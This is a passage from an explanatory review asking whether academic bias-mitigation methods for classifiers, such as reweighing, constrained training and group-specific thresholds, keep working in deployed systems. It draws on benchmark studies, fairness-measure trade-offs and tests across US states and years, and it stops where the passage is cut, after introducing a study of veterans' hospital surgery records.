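# Do academic bias-mitigation methods work in deployed systems?

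## What are bias-mitigation methods, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Bias-mitigation methods, or corrections, are changes that developers make to a system's data, training, internal workings, instructions or outputs to reduce a measured disparity between groups of people. These systems score loan applicants, rank job candidates, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or pick out benefit claims for inspection. The groups are usually those named in discrimination law, such as women and men or people of different ethnic origin. Few papers on these methods appeared before the late 2010s. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted fewer than ten publications a year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017, 46 in 2018 and 341 in total by mid-2022.

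Most of those publications report tests on stored, public data, and Hort and colleagues warn that the results "might not transfer to real-world applications". A method transfers if it reduced a disparity in testing and reduces it in live use without causing an unacceptable new harm.

Most of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and those who will not. Developers train a classifier on past cases, each of which pairs facts about a person (the features) with a recorded outcome (the label). The trained model then gives each new person a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law or the evaluator forbids unjustified differences between groups. Deleting that attribute from the data is often a weak remedy because other features,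 such as a postcode, can stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, found that disparities between groups could remain after the attribute was deleted.

### Correcting a classifier before, during and after training

Researchers group bias-mitigation methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training process, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model. Of the 341 publications, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing; 70 used more than one.

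Reweighing, a pre-processing method from Kamiran and Calders, weights the training records without changing their contents. In their example, four of five male job applicants were hired, compared with two of five female applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so if sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so the developer gives each of them a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same rule, expected share divided by observed share, gives each rejected woman a weight of 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. Under these weights the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted records. The method needs each person's sex only during training.

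Balanced training data is expected, but not guaranteed, to produce balanced decisions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains that if the classifier's predictions approximate the true labels reasonably well, independence between label and group in the training data should carry over to the predictions after deployment.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the requirement into training instead. The developer writes it as a constraint, for instance that no group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate by more than one percentage point, and searches for the most accurate classifier that respects it. The search goes in rounds:

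1. The developer trains a classifier in the normal way and measures each group's distance from the overall rate.
2. Where the distance exceeds the tolerance, the procedure raises a penalty. Selecting a member of the over-selected group becomes more expensive, and selecting a member of the under-selected group becomes cheaper.
3. The developer trains again under the new prices, measures again and adjusts the penalties again.
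4. The rounds stop when neither retraining nor a change of penalties would improve matters by more than a preset amount.

The end product is a mixture. For each new person the system draws one of the classifiers from the rounds at random and applies it. In symbols, the procedure looks for a balance point of

error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (violation of constraint k by Q),

where Q is the mixture and λₖ the penalty on constraint k. Training pushes the sum down and the penalty updates push it up.

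A theorem for this method guarantees that the mixture is nearly as accurate as any classifier that meets the constraint, and that the constraint holds for unseen people within a margin. The margin shrinks as the number of training examples from each group grows, and for most types of classifier it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so the guarantee is loose for small groups. More important for transfer, the theorem covers only unseen people from the same distribution as the training data.

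Agarwal and colleagues also compared the families on four public datasets, training on 75% of the records and testing on the other 25%. Their method generally matched or beat the rest. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than their method.

The post-processing method in that comparison comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It keeps the model's scores and gives each group its own threshold. For example, a lender might want people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan whatever their race, which the paper calls equal opportunity. The lender works out what share of each group's repayers would clear each possible threshold. For any target share, it can then find the threshold that produces that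 share in each group, and it chooses the target whose mistakes cost it the least. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires people who would default to have the same chance of a loan in every group. One threshold per group usually cannot meet both requirements, so the lender sets two for each group. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery for those in between.

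"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compared ways of setting loan-approval thresholds, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and a lender that profits when more than 82% of borrowers repay. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds kept 80.2%, and equal approval rates for every race kept 69.8%.

The choice between families often depends on what the practitioner can access. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, recommend pre-processing for people who have the training data but may not have access to the model, and in-processing for people who do have access to the model. Post-processing requires neither the training data nor the training algorithm, but group-specific thresholds require the system to know each person's group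 when it makes a decision.

Developers can correct bias in language models, which produce text instead of a yes-or-no label, by instructing them in the prompt to ignore race or sex. They can also train the models further on bias-labeled data or human feedback, which *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) classes as fine-tuning, or edit their internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) edits activations by finding the direction that separates, say, inputs about men from inputs about women, and shifting every activation along it to the midpoint between the two groups.

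### The fairness measures

Each of these methods reduces a particular disparity, and a developer can choose among several disparities. An invented example shows how these disparities differ. A welfare office uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and it handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 200 claims are faulty, and in group B, 100 are, so the base rates (the share of each group that actually has the outcome in question) are 20% and 10%. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the faulty claims and 10% of the sound ones.

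| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged (TP) | count | 160 | 80 |
| Faulty claims missed (FN) | count | 40 | 20 |
| Sound claims flagged (FP) | count | 80 | 90 |
| Sound claims left alone (TN) | count | 720 | 810 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 24% | 17% |
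| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 8% | 9% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33% | 53% |

Here Ŷ = 1 means that a claim is flagged, Y = 1 means that it is faulty, and G is the group. Demographic parity means that every group has the same flag rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G). Equalized odds means that every group has the same true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), and the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G). Predictive parity means that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G) is the same for every group, so false discovery rates are also equal.

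The office's model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity to the disadvantage of group A, whose members face investigation more often. It also fails predictive parity, to the disadvantage of group B, where more than half of the people investigated did nothing wrong.

Demographic parity is a stricter version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could satisfy demographic parity by selecting carefully from one group and at random from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. They also object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Equalized odds allows a perfect predictor, but checking it requires reliable records of who actually had the outcome.

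### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A reader might hope for a better model that satisfies all three measures at once. With unequal base rates, arithmetic stands in the way. The flag rate in any group is

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their flag rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the welfare office that is 10 points × 0.7, or 7 points, which is the distance between 24% and 17%. The difference vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags sound claims as often as faulty ones, in which case it is useless.

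Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the corresponding result for predictive parity. With FDR for the false discovery rate, her equation reads

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

For group A, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%, as expected. Now suppose the office improves its model for group B until the false discovery rate there is also 33%, while still catching 80% of faulty claims. Group B's false positive rate must then be 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%. Honest claimants in group A would be more than twice as likely to be wrongly investigated as those in group B.

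Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct. In those records, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ that much, a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

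Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores, before any threshold turns them into decisions. They consider three conditions. Calibration means that among people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% turn out to have the outcome. The other two are that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

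x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal as well. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if the conditions hold only approximately, the data must be close to one of these two cases, equal base rates or perfect prediction. Their proof makes no assumption about who or what assigns the scores, so it also applies to a panel of human judges.

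A developer therefore has to decide which gap to close, as Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applications. A claim that a method "reduced bias" means little without the name of the measure.

### Three claims behind "it works"

Someone who says a correction works may mean that the measured gap shrinks on new data, that it shrinks in live use, or that the people affected are better off.

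Academic papers nearly always test the claim about new data. Kamiran and Calders, for example, evaluated their classifiers on independent records that they had not corrected. This rules out a correction that merely fits the quirks of its training records. But the test records normally come from the same collection as the training records, with the same years, places and recording habits. Researchers also use few collections. Of the 33 methods that Waller and colleagues reviewed, 32 used the same census dataset from 1994.

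Live use adds the rest of the deployed system: its thresholds, its users, the rules around it and the population it acts on. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) adopts the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a solution built for one context will suit another. The welfare office can make this mistake even if it keeps using the model in the same place. Suppose it has brought group B's false discovery rate down to 33%, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 4.4%. A year later, only 5% of group B's claims are faulty, and the unchanged model still has the same true and false positive rates. Of every 1,000 claims, it now flags 40 faulty ones and about 42 sound ones, so the false discovery rate is back above 50%. If the office had aimed for equalized odds, this change would not have reopened the gap, because both rates stayed the same,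 but a change in how well the features predict faults could have. Only records of live decisions that include people's groups and eventual outcomes can show whether the gap stayed closed.

Whether people are better off depends on what a decision does to them. Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants a short penalty and high-risk defendants a long one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference between the two penalties times the difference in the groups' false positive rates. Suppose those rates are 10% and 4.4%, a gap of 5.6 points. If a high-risk rating adds a year in prison, people in the worse-off group who would not reoffend serve about 20 more days on average than their counterparts in the other group. If the rating adds a phone call, the same gap hardly matters. Some risk scores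 are used to direct people to support, and in those cases the model harms the people it fails to flag.

A method can also close a gap by making people worse off. In the credit data, equalized odds meant classifying every group as poorly as the group that the scores predicted worst. Lending became more conservative, so reliable borrowers of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan. In the extreme case, called leveling down, the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Hardt and colleagues warn against treating their measure as proof of fairness. To transfer, a method must cause no unacceptable new harm, though it need not be shown to make people better off. An evaluator therefore has to measure more than the gap, comparing each group's approvals, errors and penalties with what the same people would have faced without the correction.

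## How well do the methods hold up on the datasets used to test them?

In one of the broadest tests of bias-mitigation methods on public datasets, the methods significantly improved fairness in fewer than half of the cases. Other studies help explain this by showing that results depend on how researchers split the data, tune the models and assemble the test set, and on how large the fairness gap was before mitigation.

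### The standard datasets

Most comparisons use the same few datasets, above all Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used five, in these versions:

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 | Sex, race |
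| COMPAS | 6,167 | Whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years | Sex, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | 30,488 | Whether a client of a Portuguese bank would take out a term deposit | Age |
| MEPS | 15,830 | Whether an American counts as a "utilizer" of health care | Race |

In the Adult dataset, 31% of the men and 11% of the women are in the higher income group, and a classifier trained on these records predicts high incomes for men more often. Researchers call a high-income prediction the "favorable outcome", although it has no effect on the people in the dataset. A correction tested on Adult can close a gap in predictions, but researchers cannot tell from the test whether the correction makes anyone better off.

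The other two commonly used datasets, German Credit and COMPAS, also have defects. German Credit dates from 1973 to 1975. Many studies correct it for sex, which they derive from another field, but the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the encoding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Cruz and Hardt left the dataset out of *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) for this reason and because it is so small. They also left out COMPAS, citing measurement bias and label leakage, which means that the features contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

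### How a comparison works

Chen and colleagues applied the usual procedure to 938 combinations of 17 correction methods (some of them variants of one another), seven types of classifier, and eight pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute. For each combination, they shuffled the dataset, trained an ordinary classifier on 70% of the records, and measured its accuracy and its gap between groups on the other 30%. They then did the same with the correction in place. They repeated this 50 times with new random splits and used a statistical test to check whether the corrected and uncorrected results differed by more than chance.

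Researchers also needed a way to tell a good correction from a crude one, because anyone can shrink the gap between groups by making a model less accurate. Replacing a random tenth of the model's predictions with the more common class usually lowers both accuracy and the gap. Replacing all of them gives everyone the same prediction, which reduces the gap to zero. A correction is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than random replacement does for the same reduction in the gap.

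The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, with a range of 24% to 59% depending on the fairness measure. Measures of predictive performance, such as accuracy, fell significantly in 53% of cases. In 25% of cases, both fairness and performance got worse.

A method can look better than it is when it is tested on only one random split of the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested several methods on ten random splits of each of five datasets. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others in every case, and the results of a single method varied widely between splits. On Adult, for example, one in-processing method arguably offered the best balance between accuracy and equal selection rates for women and men, but the ratio of those rates varied so much between splits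 that they doubted it was the best choice. The results varied this much even though each dataset's records stayed the same, with no change of place or population. They advised researchers to report results from several splits, as the larger studies since then have done.

### Does simple thresholding match the newer methods?

Hundreds of papers presented new methods as improvements on the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. In 2023 Hardt, writing with Cruz, argued that many of these comparisons were unfair to thresholding. Suppose a new method reaches 81% accuracy and leaves a 4-point gap between groups, while thresholding an older model reaches 79% and leaves no gap. The new method's higher accuracy may come from being allowed to leave a gap, or from starting with a more accurate model, so the comparison doesn't show which correction is better.

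Cruz and Hardt removed both differences. For any tolerance r, they chose a threshold for each group that minimized errors, subject to

largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups ≤ r.

Setting r = 0 gives equalized odds, and removing the limit on r gives the most accurate decisions the model's scores allow, however large the gap. Cruz and Hardt call removing the limit "unprocessing" because it recovers the uncorrected model from a corrected one. They unprocessed every model in the comparison, picked the most accurate, and applied new thresholds to that model for each tolerance r.

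They trained 1,000 models per comparison, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and correction. The main data were five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task, and they added MEPS as a check. Across 11 comparisons and 11,000 models, thresholding the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every tolerance, within statistical error. The other methods included one from Agarwal and colleagues, who had found that post-processing sometimes made more errors than their approach. Agarwal and colleagues' method also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

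The newer methods were still useful on some tasks. On three of the five survey tasks, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. In those cases the method produced better scores, which thresholding then used. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may be one reason the scores were better.

A theorem by Hardt and colleagues explains why thresholding did so well. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, thresholding them is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Modern algorithms probably produce such scores on large tables of census data, but they may not on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Their result also covers only gaps in error rates.

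### Tuning can decide the winner

Developers choose a model's hyperparameters before training, such as the batch size (how many records it processes between updates) and the learning rate (how large each update is). A random seed sets the model's starting point and the order of the records. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) examined how much these choices affect comparisons between methods. They took seven in-processing methods and seven datasets from a 2023 benchmark, which had used one hyperparameter setting per dataset and named a method called HSIC the best overall. They reran the comparison with seven settings per dataset, several seeds and three strengths of each correction.

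On the Adult dataset, HSIC performed best under the original training settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. With a large batch size and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while two that had looked mediocre scored well on fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only the best models that each method produced across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

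They conclude that the choice of settings "can sometimes create" the apparent superiority of one method, not that tuning explains all the differences. Still, a new method's reported lead may come from its inventors' careful tuning. Developers with time to tune can often get a similar result from a method that is easier to explain or cheaper to use. Those who cannot retrain a model many times have more reason to want a method that performs steadily across settings.

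### Balanced test sets make language models look fairer

Researchers have also tried to reduce bias in language models that classify people from a written description of their record. They put worked examples in the prompt, chosen so that, for instance, women and men appear equally often with favorable outcomes. Several papers had reported good results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight methods of this kind with eight classical ones on Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit customers. On average, the classical methods had a demographic parity gap 48.3% smaller and accuracy 11.1% higher. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old. Li and colleagues repeated the test on Adult with four large models, including GPT-5, which has since been superseded, and the classical methods still did better on average.

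The earlier papers had mostly used artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people in each combination of group and outcome. Li and colleagues ran the prompt-based corrections on 512 balanced cases from Adult and on 512 cases drawn at random, three times each. The average demographic parity gap was 138.4% larger on the random cases, at about 13 points compared with about 5. The gap in true positive rates was 49.7% larger, and a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates was 36.2% larger. Results were better on the balanced set in 77.8% of the individual comparisons.

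Much of the first figure can be explained by arithmetic. In a balanced test set, half of the women and half of the men have high incomes, so the base rates are equal. In the full data, they differ by 20 percentage points. Suppose a model has the same true and false positive rates for both sexes, and its true positive rate is 50 points higher than its false positive rate. Its selection rates for women and men will differ by 20 × 0.5 = 10 points on the full data but will be equal on the balanced data. The balanced test therefore hides a gap that would appear in use.

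The other two figures are harder to interpret, because balancing should not change error rates within a group. The overall rise in the true positive gap came entirely from the comparison by race; in the comparison by sex, the average gap shrank slightly. Small samples may be part of the reason. Going by the dataset's proportions, 512 random cases would include fewer than 20 high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced set. Because gaps are always counted as positive, those measured on so few people tend to come out too large. The experiment tested only prompt-based corrections on one dataset, so its percentages do not apply to classical methods.

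### Who gains when the gap closes?

A gap can shrink because the worse-off group gained, the better-off group lost, or both. Earlier studies of image and text classifiers had found leveling down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for the same effect in tabular data. They tested eight methods on 44 tasks, built from the five datasets in the table above and four types of classifier, with 20 random splits each. In 32 of the tasks, they corrected for a single attribute, such as sex, giving 256 method-task pairs.

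The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64.1% of these pairs and fell in 3.1%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. Reweighing, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. Larger reductions in the gap went with larger increases in the disadvantaged group's rate and larger decreases in the advantaged group's.

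Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, although the changes do not cancel out exactly. One method, which adds synthetic records to balance the groups, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate by 4.9 points on average and lowered the other group's by 2.6. Still, corrections on these datasets usually moved favorable predictions toward the disadvantaged group rather than leveling down.

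It is less clear whether this group gained in a wider sense. In 60.9% of the pairs, its false positive rate also rose, so more people received a favorable prediction that their recorded outcome contradicted. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit, but in lending it could mean a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

They also applied a leading correction only to the disadvantaged group and left everyone else's predictions alone. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they corrected everyone. The total selection rate was about one percentage point higher. A lender with money to spare could approve the additional applicants, but an employer with ten vacancies would have to reject someone else for each additional person selected.

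### The benefit depends on the initial gap

The studies so far mostly compare corrections to find the best one. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, instead examined when a single correction is worth using. The paper tested ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available tool that sets group-specific thresholds, on up to three types of classifier in each of eight evaluations. These covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, farm loans, health care, education and a general benchmark collection, and gave 21 model-domain pairs.

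The correction reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 pairs where it started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 pairs where it started below 5 points. The three pairs in between all came from health care, and two of them improved. The best results came from law school data, where the gap for one classifier fell from 35.1 points to 3.0.

Two checks suggest that thresholding did better on large gaps than "9 of 14" implies:

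- **Very small groups.** Narla measured the gap between the most and least favored groups, however few people they contained. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, whose results could swing the whole measure. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 pairs improved.
- **Thresholds chosen on training data.** The remaining failure was a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorize its training records. It had classified all of them correctly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked badly on new ones and raised the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

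The second check also helps explain why Narla found failures while Cruz and Hardt, who chose their thresholds on separate records and had far more records, found strong results. The first check gives a more stable estimate by ignoring the smallest groups, so it cannot show whether the correction helped or harmed the people in them.

The evidence that the methods harm nearly fair models is weaker. The three gaps that grew went from 0.5 points to 1.6, from 0.9 to 3.1 and from 1.8 to 1.9, and all stayed well below the 10 points researchers often treat as acceptable. Two of the three came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business, not of people. A gap near zero also cannot shrink much but can easily grow by chance. The pattern does not hold for every method, either. In the credit data of Li and colleagues, the gap between women and men started at only 2.1 points, and seven of the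 eight classical corrections still reduced it, to about 1 point on average.

Narla's count also includes the same law school data twice, because two of the eight evaluations used it. Counting those data once changes the result for large gaps to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation one keeps, and to 10 of 11 or 11 of 12 after the check for small groups. The correction also changed the model's objective. The uncorrected models used a standard threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each outcome that a model correctly identifies. In consumer credit, one model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the correction the ratio was close to 1, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4%, although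 only 20% defaulted. Narla did not test an uncorrected model with the new objective, so it is unclear how much of this change came from the fairness constraint.

A developer can still use the main pattern as a rough guide to where a correction is likely to help. The pattern is also a reason to read benchmark results with care, because benchmarks tend to have large gaps. In German Credit, for example, researchers compare people under 25 with those 25 or older. Friedler and colleagues took this cut-off from earlier work, which had chosen it because it gave the largest disparity. A company whose model starts with a gap of 3 points will probably see smaller improvements than such a test produces.

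### What a benchmark win can predict

If a correction reduces a gap between groups on a benchmark, that is good evidence that it can reduce the same gap on other records from the same collection, provided that the groups are large enough to measure and the developer did not use the test results to choose the settings. This makes benchmarks useful for ruling methods out. If a correction makes both accuracy and fairness worse on an organization's own past records, there is little reason to try it on live cases.

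A method's win in one comparison is poor evidence that it will be the best choice elsewhere. In the 2022 comparison of 17 methods, the most successful one gave the best trade-off in only 30% of cases. Ganesh and colleagues found that HSIC, the overall winner of the earlier benchmark, was not clearly the best on COMPAS or German Credit. They suspect that HSIC needs large batches of records, which small datasets do not provide. Another method did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS, perhaps because COMPAS has fewer features.

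A better group average also doesn't show how the system will treat a particular person. Ganesh and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy and measured the share of people whose prediction depended on which model the developer picked. On the Adult dataset, this was 17% without a correction and between 28% and 47% with one, depending on the method. Two developers could therefore apply the same correction to the same data, report similar accuracy, and give many people opposite predictions.

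All these studies drew their training and test records from the same collections. Even Narla, who tested what happens after launch, simulated a change whose size he had set in advance. Good benchmark results therefore don't show whether the gap will stay closed when the people, the place or the year changes. This is also why some researchers have replaced Adult with newer census data that cover many states and several years.

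## Does a correction survive a change of place, time or population?

Whether a correction survives depends on what changes and which gap the correction closed. Equal error rates can survive changes that undo equal selection rates, and vice versa. In tests on census and hospital records, gaps often returned when researchers applied corrected models to another place. The evidence on whether corrections last over time is mixed.

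### What can change, and which measures it can break

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The table shows which measures are certain to hold under each kind of shift if the model and its thresholds stay the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
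| Group sizes | Features and outcomes within each group | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates (label shift) | Features of people with the same group and outcome | Can break | Holds | Can break |
| Features (covariate shift) | Chance of the outcome for a given group and features | Can break | Can break | Can break |
| The link between features and outcome | Features within each group | Holds | Can break | Can break |

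An epidemic can cause label shift, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same on a scan. A lender that starts advertising to students may see covariate shift. Its applicants become younger and poorer, but an applicant with a given record is as likely to repay as before.

The measures differ because each requires a different mix of features to stay the same. An unchanged model treats the same features in the same way, so demographic parity holds as long as each group keeps the same mix of features, even if those features now relate differently to the outcome. Equalized odds holds as long as the mix stays the same among people who share both a group and an outcome. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use these conditions to explain why corrections fail in new places.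 They also warn that real shifts are often compound, meaning several things change at once. For example, a new medical device may produce different images and also be used on healthier or sicker patients.

Researchers do not always agree on which changes in the data a correction should handle. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) notes that some methods assume new data will resemble the training data, while others assume the training data contain misleading correlations that will disappear in use. The primer proposes that experts draw a diagram of causes and mark each path from group to outcome as fair or unfair. It then defines the fairest model as the one that would perform best on data without the unfair paths, even if such data are hypothetical.

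### How a new base rate reopens a gap

An invented example shows how much a change in base rates can matter. A city trains a model on past investigations of welfare claims, in which 60% of group A's claims and 50% of group B's were faulty. It then corrects the model so that the false positive share, the wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, is 15% in both groups. Only people with sound claims can be wrongly flagged, so

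false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − base rate).

This gives 15/40 = 37.5% for group A and 15/50 = 30% for group B. The equal shares conceal unequal error rates.

In live use, the model screens all claims instead of just the suspicious ones investigators had picked, and only 7% of claims in each group are faulty. If the error rates hold, the false positive shares become 0.93 × 37.5% = 34.9% and 0.93 × 30% = 27.9%. The gap grows from zero to 7 points, and group A's false positive share more than doubles.

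Suppose the city had aimed for equalized odds, with a false positive rate of one third in both groups. In testing, the false positive shares would have been 13.3% and 16.7%, so this model would have looked worse on the city's chosen measure, but in use both shares would have been 31%.

Equalized odds survives only if the error rates stay the same. They will change if sound claims in general differ from those investigators previously picked. A gap can also reverse. If 40% of group A's claims had been faulty after deployment, the first model's false positive shares would have been 22.5% for group A and 27.9% for group B, to group B's disadvantage. Amsterdam saw a reversal when it piloted its corrected welfare model.

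### The same corrections in 50 states

The Adult dataset is a poor guide even to other census data. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the problem to the dataset's $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, about 24% of Americans with an income earned more than $50,000, compared with only about half that share among Black people and among women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard classifier trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, although models often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

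Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original census records, which give exact incomes, and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they applied a pre-processing method, the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues, and group-specific decision thresholds. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with the income threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, than with it near $50,000. Tests run only on Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy is usually lost when a model is made fairer.

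"Retiring Adult" introduced five prediction tasks to replace the UCI Adult dataset, using a newer census survey that covered every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The effects of bias correction varied by state even when each income model was trained, corrected and tested in the same state. The pre-processing method reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

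Moving a model from one state to another could raise or lower its accuracy, and could widen or narrow its demographic parity gap. A model whose thresholds gave every racial group the same selection rate in one state could have a substantial gap in another.

One response is to correct a model separately for each place. Accuracy was 79.2% with one national model and one set of group-specific thresholds, and 80.2% with a separate model and set of thresholds for each state. Both approaches left a gap of less than one point between White and Black people nationwide. The pre-processing method left a gap of 16.6 points when applied nationally and 14.0 points when applied state by state.

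An organization without local data has to use a model trained elsewhere. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) trained an income model on each state's 2019 data, corrected it with reweighing and an in-processing method, and tested it in the other states. The corrected models generally had smaller gaps in error rates than uncorrected ones, so some of the benefit carried over. But the results varied widely, and the gaps between White people and the combined "other" group remained larger than those between White and Black people.

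A corrected model trained on national data that excluded the test state usually had smaller gaps than a model trained on data from one other state. But it still left unusually large gaps between Black and White people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. The Montana result means little because the data include only 20 Black people there, but Missouri's include about 2,200. The two studies used different fairness measures, but together they suggest that a local model is best and a national model is safer than one from another state.

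Ghodsi and colleagues also suggest comparing the features of the two populations before moving a model. In their data, larger differences tended to go with larger gaps, but the pattern was loose. North Carolina was the state most similar to the others and Massachusetts the least similar, yet North Carolina had the worse equalized odds score, 0.35 compared with 0.30 for Massachusetts.

### Changes over time

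In the census data, results worsened less over time than across places. Ding and colleagues trained national income models on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a correction. However, national figures can hide local changes. Chen, Raab and colleagues (*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, 2022) used the same survey to show that a model trained on one state's 2014 data could be less accurate and less equal between women and men in 2018.

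Medical records over a longer period show clearer changes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured gaps by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They applied no bias-mitigation method, so the study shows how the gaps change without one.

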